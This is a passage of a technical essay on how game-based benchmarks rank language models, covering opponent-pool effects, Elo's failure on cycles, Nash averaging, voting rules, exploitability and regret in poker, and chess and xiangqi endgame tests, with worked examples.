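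Much therefore depends on the goal stated in the prompt. Backmann and colleagues gave their models no explicit goal, so a model that sacrificed profit to protect privacy made no strategic mistake. If a model is instructed to maximise expected winnings, as in Game Arena's poker prompt, a friendlier story is no reason to give up chips. Running the same stories with and without a stated goal would help separate values from skill. If stating the goal removes the framing effect, the effect probably came from the model's choice of what to value; otherwise, the model is either playing badly or ignoring its instructions.

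Paraphrases, formatting and decorative themes don't change the game, so evaluators can average results over them and report how much the results vary between prompts, along with the margin of error due to chance. They should also run the same prompt twice, because otherwise they can't tell the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs. They should report results separately when the wording changes who the players are, what they want or who else gets hurt, because an average over friends and business rivals doesn't predict behaviour towards either. A company that will always use one fixed prompt can test the model with that prompt alone, but a public leaderboard shouldn't rely on a single wording.

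## How much does a score depend on the opponents?

A new prompt can change how a model plays. A new set of opponents can change its score even if it plays exactly as before. Suppose A beats B in 70% of their games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%:

| Win rate of | against A | against B | against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| **B** | 30% | – | 70% | 50% |
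| **C** | 70% | 30% | – | 50% |

Now a copy of B joins the pool and wins half of its games against the original. A usually beats B, so A's average rises to (70 + 70 + 30) ÷ 3 ≈ 57%, while C, which usually loses to B, falls to 43%. With ten copies of B in the pool, including the original, A would average 66% and C 34%, even though none of them plays any differently.

Benchmarks rarely include exact copies of a model, but they often include closely related ones. Of the 39 models on the Unified Leaderboard, 14 come from OpenAI and 12 from Anthropic, and many of them are successive versions of the same model. If those versions share a weakness, a rival that happens to exploit it gets credit for doing so against each version.

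### Why one rating cannot describe a cycle

Researchers call a pattern like this non-transitivity. Elo ratings can't represent it, because they always favour the player with the higher rating, and A can't be above B, B above C and C above A. A 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of 147 points, so the first two results put A 294 points above C, while the third puts C 147 points above A. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the general condition. Ratings can reproduce every win rate only if, for any three players,

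lead of A over B + lead of B over C + lead of C over A = 0

where each lead is the one that the pair's own win rate implies. In the example the sum is about 440.

When no ratings fit every pairing, the best fit still reproduces each player's total number of wins. If all pairs play equally often, A, B and C get the same rating, so the predicted win rate is 50% in every pairing. After the copy of B enters, A's rating is 70 points above C's, which predicts that A beats C in 60% of their games, although A actually wins 30%.

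Real programs can form such cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at game results between the Go program Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one with a value network (which judges positions) and one with a policy network (which proposes moves). The value version beat the policy version 70% of the time, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

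Copies of an agent can also distort Elo ratings when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the many close results against B outweigh the lopsided result between A and C, and Elo predicts that A will beat C only about 63% of the time.

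One solution is to give each player more than one number. Balduzzi and colleagues add two, x and y, and predict the log-odds of a win from

A's rating − B's rating + (x of A × y of B − y of A × x of B)

The part in brackets can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at once. This version correctly predicted the favourite in all three Go pairings. It predicts individual matches better but doesn't produce a single ranking. Lanctot and colleagues also point out that copies can still distort it.

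### Who beat whom in poker

In Game Arena's poker tournament, GPT-5.2 was the only one of ten models to win most of its matches against every opponent, with win rates from 57% to 76%. OpenAI's o3 had a losing record only against GPT-5.2 and split its matches evenly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grok 4 ranked third by chips despite a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Claude Opus 4.5, ranked just below it, won 59% of its matches against Sonnet and 48% against o3.

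GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin, yet it won 55% of its matches against Gemini 3 Flash and 65% against Gemini 3 Pro. Each pairing played 200 episodes of 100 hands. If Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted each episode as a match, luck could easily explain the 55% but is very unlikely to explain the 65%. The way the models' playing styles interacted may have been responsible. GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands when it was first to act, and Gemini 3 Pro often folded to such raises, so GPT-5 mini could win many small pots without a good hand. It lost heavily by playing the same way against opponents who called or raised back.

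GPT-5 mini lost 95 BB/100 on average, which added 95 ÷ 9 ≈ 10.5 BB/100 to a typical opponent's overall score. Grok 4, which beat it in 90% of their matches, probably won more from it than most did. If Grok won 150 BB/100 in that pairing, for example, its average against the other eight opponents was

(9 × 27 − 150) ÷ 8 ≈ 12 BB/100

or less than half of its published score. This isn't a reason to dismiss the score, because the prompt told the models to exploit weaknesses, and punishing a weak player is a real skill in poker. But it is a poor guide to how Grok would do at a table of strong players.

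Ratings can move for the same reason. The Unified Leaderboard grew from 23 models to 39 during 2026, and eight of the original models re-entered with an updated harness. Plomecka and colleagues held the average rating of the 15 unchanged models fixed to keep the scale from drifting. Even so, two of those unchanged models moved: GPT-5.5 fell by 27 points and GPT-5.2 rose by 13. The gap between them shrank from 147 points to 107, which lowers GPT-5.5's predicted win rate against GPT-5.2 from 70% to 65%. GPT-5.5's 95% interval was 302 to 319 before the change and 277 to 290 after it. The intervals don't overlap because each one accounts only for luck against a given set of opponents, not for a change in the set.

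### Roles and teammates in Werewolf

In a team game, a score depends on partners as well as opponents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 31,472 games of Werewolf between eight models, with roles assigned at random. The village team has an edge, so drawing village roles more often helps a model. This luck mostly evens out over so many games, but village play still makes up three-quarters of a model's average win rate, because six of the eight seats belong to the village. A model that wins 60% of its games as a villager and 40% as a werewolf averages 55%. So does one that wins 57% and 49%, though the second model is much better at deception.

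Ratings split by role show these differences. The two Gemini 3 models did well on both sides. Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had negative ratings as the seer, who has to share private knowledge without arousing suspicion. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role.

The researchers first compared pairs of models to find out which models were good teammates. They counted a result whenever both members of one pair won and both members of another lost. Eight models make 28 pairs, and nearly half of the possible comparisons between pairs had no games. Several pairs tied, including the top three, so the ranking was inconclusive.

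They then tried replacing one teammate at a time. Take all the recorded teams that included model X in a given role, and find the win rate of each. Next, look up the win rate of the same team with model Y in X's place. The value of the substitution is

average of (win rate with Y − win rate with X)

over all of those teams. (The published formula has the subtraction the other way round, which contradicts the explanation beside it.) If Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 40% of their games as werewolves, and Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet won 50%, replacing Grok with Gemini would be worth ten points with that partner.

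Substituting Gemini 3 Pro improved the average result in every role, whichever model it replaced. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 were also good replacements for any model except Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 mini and the two Grok models were generally weak teammates, while the value of a model like Sonnet depended on its role and on which model it replaced. The average effect of a substitution is stronger evidence of individual skill than a team's win rate, because it covers many combinations of partners. Estimates for single teams are still rough, because eight models can fill the four ordinary villager seats in 330 ways, which leaves about 95 games for each.

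### When a cycle is only luck

The Werewolf results also show how easily a small tournament can produce a false cycle. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew an arrow from one model to another whenever the first had won more often than the second in the games where their results differed. With all 31,472 games, the arrows formed no cycles. When they resampled the games at random, samples of the full size contained 0.047 cycles on average, while samples of 1,000 games contained about two.

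Some cycles will probably appear even if no model has a real edge. Among three equal models, ignoring ties, there are eight equally likely patterns of who leads whom, and two are cycles. Eight equal models form 56 groups of three, so chance alone would produce about 14 three-way cycles. A claimed cycle is therefore credible only if each of its three leads is too large to be plausibly due to chance. For leads as small as 57% to 43%, establishing this takes several hundred games per pairing.

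The lack of cycles in Werewolf doesn't rule them out in two-player games. Each Werewolf comparison averages over many teammates and opponents, which probably obscures the interactions between playing styles that can produce a cycle in poker.

### Nash averaging

One remedy for an average distorted by the choice of opponents is to calculate how much weight each opponent should get. Balduzzi and colleagues do this with an imaginary game between two players, each of whom picks a model from the pool. The payoff is the log-odds that one player's model beats the other's. At equilibrium, each player picks at random from a mixture of models that no other choice can beat on average. A model's rating, called its Nash average, is its average payoff against this mixture.

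In the opening example, the equilibrium mixture gives A, B and C a third each, and all three models have a rating of zero. When the copy of B enters, the two versions share B's third, and every rating stays at zero. Any split of that third would be an equilibrium, so the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly (the maximum-entropy equilibrium). An evaluator could then add any number of weak or redundant models without skewing the result.

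However, Nash averaging may ignore most of the data. If one model beats all the others, the mixture consists of that model alone. GPT-5.2 beat every opponent at poker, so Nash averaging based on match wins would rate the other nine models only by their results against GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 would tie because each won 42% of its matches against GPT-5.2, and the other eight-ninths of their play would not affect their ratings.

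Ratings can also jump after a tiny change in the results. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C is slightly ahead of A, the three form a cycle and all get the same rating. If A is slightly ahead, A beats everyone and takes all the weight, and B's rating drops to the equivalent of an 18% win rate. A single game between A and C could decide the outcome. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that ratings can jump this way, and that evaluators can't choose the weights themselves.

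Lanctot and colleagues object to the filtering too, especially when the method chooses tasks as well as opponents, because it picks the tasks adversarially. In the original test on 54 Atari video games, a human player tied with the best programs because the equilibrium gave more weight to games where the programs had less of an advantage. That may be a fair correction to a biased set of games, but an evaluator who cares about all 54 would want a different average. Lanctot and colleagues add that the method needs scores on a common scale and can be very sensitive to which models are included.

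### Matches as votes

Lanctot and colleagues propose ranking models the way elections rank candidates instead. They treat each match or task as a voter that ranks the models, and combine the rankings with a voting rule. Only the rankings are combined, so chess results and poker chips can both count without being converted to a common scale.

They illustrate this with a pentathlon in which C beats both A and B in most events, but Elo rates A and C equal. This could happen if C beats A and B by three events to two each, while A beats B by four to one, so that A and C each win six of their ten comparisons. Voting theorists call C the Condorcet winner, the candidate who wins every head-to-head contest, and many voting rules always rank such a candidate first.

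No ordinary rule has every desirable property:

| Voting rule | How it works | Always picks a Condorcet winner | Unaffected by copies | If two separate sets of votes pick the same winner, so does their union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Borda** | points for each place in a ranking | no | no | yes |
| **Copeland** | counts head-to-head contests won | yes | no | no |
| **Ranked pairs** | accepts the widest margins first and skips any that would complete a cycle | yes | yes | no |
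| **Maximal lotteries** | gives each candidate a probability of winning | yes | yes | yes |

No rule can have both the first and last properties unless it uses chance. Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict because they return probabilities instead of a fixed winner. A program finds these probabilities by solving a game like the one in Nash averaging, with the margin of votes between two models as the payoff. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery of maximal lotteries that extends them to other kinds of payoff.

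So a dominant model receives all the weight here as well. Lanctot and colleagues deal with this by repeatedly recording the winner or group of winners, removing them, and holding a new election among the rest. In Game Arena's poker results, GPT-5.2 would come first, and o3 would win the second round, perhaps jointly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that win the same round have no clear order among themselves, so grouping them represents a cycle more accurately than giving them equal ratings.

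Voting discards the size of each win, which is a drawback in poker. Researchers disagree about how to count duplicate tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues want ten versions of one task to count the same as one, since the repetition may be an accident of how someone assembled the test. Lanctot and colleagues want repetition to matter, because it lets evaluators give more weight to tasks they consider important. The second view seems better for a benchmark with a stated purpose, provided that its designers choose the weights deliberately. Both groups agree that adding duplicate opponents should not change the scores.

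### Letting a third player choose the test

Game Arena's Werewolf rating adapts a method for rating chatbots from *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025). In the original method, two players each choose a model, and a third chooses a prompt to separate those models. In the Werewolf version, the third player chooses a role instead.

Liu and colleagues were concerned about how average scores affect the models that developers build, so they simulated a leaderboard on which each new model had to reach first place. With Elo ratings, new models specialised in whichever skill was most common among the prompts, because improving that skill raised the average fastest. Adding the prompts that best separated the existing models increased this specialisation. With ratings from an equilibrium, new models kept improving at a variety of skills.

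A model's rating is how much a player would gain by switching to it from the equilibrium. No player can gain by switching away from an equilibrium, so the best possible rating is about zero. In Werewolf, Gemini 3 Pro scores 0.1%, which is within the margin of error of zero, and GPT-5 mini scores −6.8%.

The main difficulty is that a game with three players can have many equilibria that imply different ratings. Liu and colleagues show that a seemingly neutral choice, the equilibrium with the most evenly spread weight, brings back the problem of copies. With two options, A and B, the most even spread gives each half the weight. Adding a copy of B gives each of the three options a third, so B and its copy together have two-thirds. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the usual measure of evenness with one that counts similar options together.

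Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe their rating only as a maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium. Unless their software includes the correction, adding several near-identical models could shift the Werewolf ratings. The third player also favours roles on which models differ widely, even if those roles have little to do with how people will use the models.

These methods are most useful when the results contain real cycles or many near-copies. The Werewolf data had no cycles, and simpler methods gave the same order. A complete table of who beat whom would be more useful to most readers than any of these ratings, because a company could weight the opponents by how often it expects to meet them.

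### When both players can gain

In chess or poker, a high score at least means that a player got the better of someone. In a general-sum game, it may mean only that the player had a generous partner. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with these points in each round:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 each | player 0, partner 5 |
| **Player defects** | player 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

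Suppose each of three players plays ten rounds with every type of player, including a copy of itself. Defector always defects and Cooperator always cooperates. Reciprocator cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move.

| Points earned by | with Cooperator | with Reciprocator | with Defector | Average | Average for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defector** | 50 | 14 | 10 | 24.7 | 31.0 |
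| **Reciprocator** | 30 | 30 | 9 | 23.0 | 47.7 |
| **Cooperator** | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20.0 | 56.7 |

Defector has the highest average only because it scored 50 points against Cooperator. If a second Reciprocator replaces Cooperator among the partners, Defector drops from first to last while playing by the same rules. Its average falls to 12.7, while Reciprocator's stays at 23 and Cooperator's at 20.

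Joint payoff, the total for both players, reverses the original ranking. It is the natural measure if the goal is for models to work well together, but it isn't a pure measure of skill either. Cooperator comes first partly because it lets Defector exploit it, which earns the two of them 50 points in total, while Reciprocator defends itself against Defector and their total is only 23.

Equilibrium ratings still depend on the opponents, because a game can have more than one equilibrium. If everyone plays Defector, switching to either of the other two strategies loses points, so that is an equilibrium. Everyone playing Reciprocator is also an equilibrium, since nobody gains by switching. Against the first equilibrium, Defector scores highest with 10 points and Cooperator lowest with none. Against the second, Reciprocator and Cooperator each earn 30 points and Defector earns 14.

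The Unified Leaderboard avoids this choice because Plomecka and colleagues score its one general-sum game, Bargaining, only as a win, draw or loss. A model that gets 9 points from a deal therefore loses if its partner gets 10, while a model that gets 3 points wins if its partner gets 2. If a failed negotiation, which earns both models nothing, counts as a draw, the first model would get a better rating by refusing the deal than by accepting it.

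Evaluators can make individual payoffs comparable by giving every model the same fixed partner, as Backmann and colleagues did with partners that always cooperated or always defected. But such partners don't respond to what the model does, so the test can't show whether the model can win or keep a partner's cooperation.

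## Can distance from perfect play replace the win rate?

Once researchers have solved a game, they can compare a model's play against perfect play instead of against whichever opponents a benchmark includes. Kuhn poker, which has three cards and a single bet, is small enough to show how much difference this makes.

Suppose the only opponent in a test is a timid second player who bets and calls with the 3 but never with the 1 or the 2. Bettor, who always moves first, bets every hand. The opponent folds two times in three, which gives Bettor a chip. Otherwise the opponent holds the 3, calls and wins two chips, so Bettor's average is

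⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2 = 0

Balancer plays one of the equilibrium strategies. She always passes first. If the opponent then bets, she folds the 1, calls with the 2 a third of the time and always calls with the 3. In the four deals where the timid opponent holds the 1 or the 2, both players pass, and she comes out two chips ahead in total. In the other two deals the opponent holds the 3 and bets. She loses one chip with the 1 and an average of 4/3 with the 2. Over all six deals, that makes

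(2 − 1 − 4/3) ÷ 6 = −1/18

So Bettor wins more, and a longer test would only confirm it. But an opponent who noticed the constant betting would start calling with the 2 as well. He would then win two chips with the 3, break even with the 2 and lose one with the 1, which holds Bettor to (−2 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = −1/3. No opponent can hold Balancer below −1/18. A third player, Folder, copies Balancer but always folds the 2 to a bet:

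| Average chips per hand | against the timid opponent | against an equilibrium opponent | against a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bettor** | 0 | −1/9 | −1/3 |
| **Balancer** | −1/18 | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| **Folder** | 0 | −1/18 | −1/6 |

A benchmark built around the timid opponent would rank Balancer last, although she is the only one of the three whom nobody can exploit.

### Regret and exploitability in practice

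To measure the regret of a single decision, an evaluator must assume how the rest of the game will be played. Shadarevian and colleagues assume that both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the deal, and count the chips that an action gives up compared with the best action. Suppose Bettor holds the 2. Betting wins one chip if her opponent holds the 1 and loses two if her opponent holds the 3, for an average of −½. Passing would have averaged −⅓, so the bet has a regret of 1/6. With the 1 or the 3, betting has no regret against an equilibrium opponent. Bettor holds the 2 a third of the time, so her average regret is 1/18 of a chip per hand, which is the gap between her and Balancer in the middle column.

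Exploitability applies to a whole strategy. A program works backwards from the end of the game and picks the opponent's most profitable action at each point, given how the player acts with every possible hand. Bettor's exploitability is −1/18 − (−1/3) = 5/18, and Folder's is 1/9. (Some researchers add up the exploitability of the two players and others average it, so published figures can differ by a factor of two.)

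Folder has no regret against an equilibrium opponent, because calling and folding with the 2 have the same expected payoff. Always folding the 2 becomes a mistake only when an opponent notices and bluffs with every 1. A model can therefore make no measurable errors, break even with a perfect player and still be exploitable.

To calculate exploitability exactly, the evaluator needs the player's probabilities at every decision. A conventional poker program can output them directly, but for a language model the evaluator has to estimate them by repeating each prompt many times. Leduc poker, a six-card game with two rounds of betting, has 936 distinct decision situations, according to *StratFormer* (2026), a paper about a program that adapts to its opponents. Collecting a hundred answers in each would take 93,600 replies. The estimates would still be noisy, which makes a player look more exploitable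 than it is. For example, if a player bluffs exactly a third of the time, a sample of ten answers can't match that proportion.

Exploitability also measures only the worst case. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) compares two chess programs. One is strong but loses to one clever line of play, and the other always resigns. A perfect opponent beats both, so they are equally exploitable, though the first is a much better player.

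### Chess engines as a substitute

Nobody has solved chess, so researchers use a strong engine such as Stockfish in place of perfect play. The simplest measure is how often the model picks the engine's move. This treats a move that is almost as good as a blunder, so most researchers measure how much worse the position became. Engines value positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. *VAM* (2026), a study of training language models on chess, defines the loss from a move as

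centipawn loss = max(0, value before the move − value after it)

with both values taken from the mover's side. The average depends on how the evaluator weights the moves. If a model loses 100 centipawns per move in a 20-move game and 50 per move in an 80-move game, its average is 75 when each game counts equally but 60 when each move does.

The same loss can also matter a great deal or hardly at all. As *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of models' chess commentary, explains, giving up a pawn can turn a draw into a loss, but it changes nothing in a position that is already overwhelmingly won. Researchers therefore often convert centipawns into an estimated chance of winning, usually with a formula from the chess site Lichess:

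chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

Losing 100 centipawns in a level position lowers a player's estimated chance of winning from 50% to 41%. For a player who is 1,000 centipawns ahead, the same loss lowers it by only one percentage point. Kolasani and colleagues call a move a blunder if it lowers the estimate by 30 points, a mistake if by 20 and an inaccuracy if by 10. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues average these estimates over many games to find the stage at which a model falls behind, which a win rate can't show.

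### Twenty-seven solved games

Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of their 50 computer-generated card games. Ten models then played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategies, playing each deal from both seats. None of the models beat the equilibrium, as the theory predicts. The five leading models broke even, but the 95% interval ran from −0.24 to +0.28 chips per deal, so the matches alone can't rule out a modest loss.

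Scoring each decision is more precise. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated the regret of 66,306 tournament decisions in 24 of the solved games. GPT-6 Astra chose an action with zero regret 99.1% of the time overall, and at least 98.6% of the time in each third of the games by difficulty. The leading models as a group dropped from 98% in the easiest third to 93% in the hardest, and the weakest models dropped from 89% to 69%. The figures for the hardest third come from only two games, because most hard games were too large to solve.

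These percentages need a baseline. Bettor never looks at her cards, yet two-thirds of her bets have zero regret, because only the bet with the 2 is wrong. A rate of 69% may therefore be poor if many of the decisions were easy. The percentage also doesn't reflect the size of each error, so it is useful to report average regret in chips as well.

### Can models randomise?

The equilibrium often requires a player to mix its actions, as Balancer does with the 2. At such points, Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these points, and the strongest models nearly always gave the action that the equilibrium uses more often, so they play rather like Folder.

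The researchers measured the gap as the share of a model's answers that would have to change to match the equilibrium mix, minus the share expected by chance from a perfect mixer. The result was 0.19 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.39 for Llama 3.3 70B. Shadarevian and colleagues conclude that no model mixes as the equilibrium does, though GPT-5.4 came close at 0.07, with an interval that extends to zero. Some of the Google models ran with a fixed random seed, which made their ten answers repeat, so their high figures are weak evidence about whether they can mix.

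In these games, a best-responding opponent could gain little from the models' predictability: about 0.02 chips per deal from GPT-6 Astra's failure to mix, 0.06 from the leading models on average and 0.13 from the weakest. But the calculation assumes that the models play the equilibrium everywhere else, so it doesn't measure their full exploitability. The single-deal format also gave opponents no chance to notice a habit. Over a hundred hands against the same opponent, as in Game Arena, a predictable model could lose much more.

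A model may fail to mix its moves correctly because it doesn't know the right proportions or because it can't choose moves in those proportions. *Failure to Mix* (2025) gave models a version of Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The models could work out the correct mixture in their reasoning but then didn't follow it.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) uses an external randomiser to separate the two problems. In the paper's game, a player's equilibrium mixture has to leave the opponent indifferent between the two options, so it depends on the opponent's prizes and not on the player's own. Without the randomiser, models nearly always made the same choice, and their own prize and the order of the options influenced which one. Even when the prompt prescribed the proportions, they usually picked the likelier action. The randomiser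 largely fixed this problem, but some models stopped using it as their own prize grew. Human players also respond to their own prizes in this way.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) had also supplied the randomness, in a game based on an old Chinese story about horse racing. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and races each once. In every round both players secretly pick a horse, and the faster one earns a point. If a player picks at random from the remaining horses, every order the opponent could choose does equally well on average, so the opponent can't exploit random play. Before each choice, the software privately suggested a randomly drawn horse, which the model could use or ignore.

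Yang tested five models in ten tournaments per pairing and measured how strongly their choices indicated that they were following the suggestions. In the first round, picking the suggested horse multiplies the odds that a model is following the suggestions by 4.6, and picking any other horse multiplies them by 0.4. The two weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro, rarely followed the suggestions under any prompt. Doubao kept racing its fastest horses early. When the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium, the stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, followed the suggestions much more against one another. Against weaker models they chose deliberately, which is the right response to a predictable opponent, and won.

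This is a neat way to separate the decision to randomise from the ability to do it. But a model that is told random play is optimal and given a random horse only has to follow a hint. The measure would also miss a model that shuffled its horses well without help.

### Playing against a known strategy

An evaluator can also test directly whether a model finds the best response to a particular opponent. Shadarevian and colleagues had three models write programs that play complete strategies for both seats of 20 games. Five models then played against these programs with the program's strategy in the prompt, and three of the five also played without seeing it.

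Seeing the strategy was worth 0.72 chips per game on average, with an interval of 0.19 to 1.30. Five of the games were small enough to calculate the best and worst possible responses to each program, which gives an efficiency score:

efficiency = (payoff − worst possible payoff) ÷ (best possible payoff − worst possible payoff)

| | Strategy shown | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 1.02 | 0.81 |
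| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.98 | – |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 0.97 | – |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are due to luck. Four models exploited a known strategy almost perfectly, including Gemma, which was in the middle of the main ranking. Llama did no better when it could read exactly what its opponent would do. The two stronger models scored lower with the strategy hidden partly because they lacked information about it.

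A score of 0.53 isn't necessarily as bad as it looks, because the midpoint has no special meaning. Against the timid opponent in Kuhn poker, the best response earns 1/6 of a chip per hand and the worst loses 1/3. Balancer's efficiency is therefore

(−1/18 + 1/3) ÷ (1/6 + 1/3) ≈ 0.56

while Bettor scores 0.67. Efficiency measures exploitation and exploitability measures safety, so a strategy can do well on one and badly on the other.

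### When the reference is only a fairly good player

*LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tested models on positions instead of whole games. Ludo is a race in which each player moves four pieces around a board by rolling a die and can send opponents' pieces back to the start. Jain and Kumar wrote 480 positions, 40 for each of 12 kinds of decision, such as whether to capture a piece or bring one home. They compared each model's choice with the choice of a program that searches two moves ahead, averages over the dice and scores the resulting positions with a hand-made formula.

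Six models chose the same move as the program only 40% to 46% of the time. Jain and Kumar conclude that more than half of the models' moves were suboptimal, but that follows only if the program always chose the best move. The program won 59% of 200 games against a simple rule that takes the largest immediate gain, with a margin of error of about seven points, so it is better than that rule but may be far from perfect. Choosing a different move from the program is also hardly an error when the two moves are nearly equal.

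DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku also had almost identical overall rates of agreement with the program, at 46% and 45%, but opposite styles of play. When a piece could either finish or capture, the program always finished and Haiku finished 88% of the time, while DeepSeek-Chat always captured. After rolling a six, the program always brought out a new piece and DeepSeek-Chat did so 88% of the time, while Haiku moved a piece already on the board 95% of the time. Qwen-2.5-7B also reached 46% agreement, even though about 40% of its moves were illegal.

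Testing fixed positions lets researchers change one thing at a time. When Jain and Kumar added a sentence about an opponent's earlier capture and left the board unchanged, Qwen-Plus switched its move 33% of the time. The effect of such a change would be very hard to isolate in full games.

### Finding the right move and winning

A model that finds a good move may still be unable to follow it up. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tests this with XiangqiBench, a set of 119 endgames in xiangqi (Chinese chess). In every position the model's side can force checkmate, typically in five of its own moves, and the opponent is a strong engine called Pikafish. Each of twelve models played every position three times with a full view of the board and three times with only a record of the moves, for 8,568 attempts in all.

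When the models could see the board, they began with the engine's preferred move in 26.1% of attempts, compared with 3.3% for random legal moves. They won only 13.9% of the attempts that began this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the first move 45.1% of the time but won 22.1% of its attempts, and GPT-5.5 found it 42.9% of the time but won 9.0%. A test that scored only the first move would therefore have given these two models success rates two to five times their actual win rates.

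Small error rates add up quickly in such positions. A model that has found the first of five moves and has a 61% chance of finding each of the other four wins about 14% of the time (0.61⁴). Chai and colleagues point out that real errors are less regular, because wins were concentrated in certain positions. Even in those positions success was unreliable, as Gemini won 46 of the 119 positions at least once but only seven in all three attempts.

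Some of the other attempts may have begun with a different winning move, which would make the agreement rate too low. But such moves can't have helped much, since the models won only 0.8% of those attempts. In two positions that Pikafish couldn't load, a simpler program defended instead, and these two positions accounted for 39 of the 178 wins with the board in view. Without them, the overall win rate falls from 4.2% to 3.3%. The software also wrongly reported to the models that neither king was ever in check, which may have prevented some wins.

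The gap is probably larger in these positions than in ordinary play, because in 106 of them the opponent also threatens a forced checkmate, so one slow move can lose the game at once. The risk is in scoring only a first move or a selection of convenient positions, and the result doesn't count against scoring decisions in general. Shadarevian and colleagues scored the decisions that models made throughout their games, including the difficult ones that came after a good start.

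### Weak opponents

Perfect play in the equilibrium sense protects a player against the best possible opponent, but most opponents are worse. Balancer, for example, loses to the timid opponent, although she could have won 1/6 of a chip per hand by bluffing with the 1 and folding the 2 to a bet.

The same thing happened to GPT-6 Astra, the top-ranked model in the card-game tournament. In one of the games, a public announcement reveals who holds the queen, so the other player must hold the jack or the king. At equilibrium, that player bets with every king and bluffs with the jack nine times out of thirteen, which leaves the queen's holder indifferent between calling and folding. Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama, which called with the queen every time. Each bluff lost six chips, and Astra finished well below average in the game despite having solved it correctly. GPT-5.4 derived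 the same equilibrium but folded its queens, which happened to be correct because the other models almost never bluffed.

Astra's bluff was a defensible strategic choice because its prompt didn't identify the opponent and it had no earlier deals to learn from. If it had seen Llama call with the queen twenty times, continuing to bluff would have been a clear mistake, but it would still have received a perfect score when compared with equilibrium play.

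Specialised programs face the same choice. Obscuro plays Fog of War chess, where players can't see most of the opponent's pieces. According to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), it tries to play close to an equilibrium and doesn't model its opponent. It occasionally risks losing in the first few moves, even to a beginner. That risk makes sense against an expert, but Obscuro could beat a beginner more safely.

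*AlphaExploitem* (2026), which presents a poker program that learns to exploit weak play, suggests a sensible way to report both qualities. It compares the program's winnings against each weak opponent with the most that anyone could win against that opponent, then separately tests the program against an equilibrium player. On Leduc poker, the program came close to breaking even against the equilibrium player. But Folder would pass that test too, so the test doesn't replace a calculation of exploitability.

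### Several equilibria, or none within reach

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff, so it makes sense to speak of perfect play. With more players, a player's expected payoff can differ between equilibria. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, the second player can shift winnings from one opponent to the other by changing a single choice, and all three players remain in equilibrium.

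General-sum games have the same problem. Pechon-Elkins and Chun originally judged cooperation in their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by the equilibrium for a game with a known last round. If both players know that round 15 is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Cooperating in round 14 then can't earn a later reward, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round. By this standard, models that cooperated in 89% to 95% of their valid moves were nearly always wrong.

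However, the prompt didn't tell the models when the game would end. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good, and both believe that another round will follow with probability δ. Cooperation earns 3 points per round, while defecting earns 5 points once and 1 point in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

which is true if δ is at least ½. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so theory alone can't tell an evaluator whether a cooperating model played well. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the benchmark and now report the cooperation rates without a target.

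In larger games, perfect play may be clearly defined, but nobody can calculate it. The biggest success so far is two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues published a strategy for it that a perfect opponent can beat by only about 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Hold'em without fixed bet sizes is a far larger game. Of the 50 generated card games, 23 remain unsolved, including most of the hard ones, where the models differ most. Exact measures are therefore available mainly for games that the best models already play almost perfectly.

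For no-limit hold'em, *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) has each model play 5,000 hands against a strong poker program and adjusts the results for luck with AIVAT. Every model faces the same program, so adding new models doesn't change the old scores. But the result is still a utility score against one opponent. A program that plays close to equilibrium doesn't search for weaknesses, so it may not exploit a habit like Folder's.

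### When the benchmark's equilibrium is wrong

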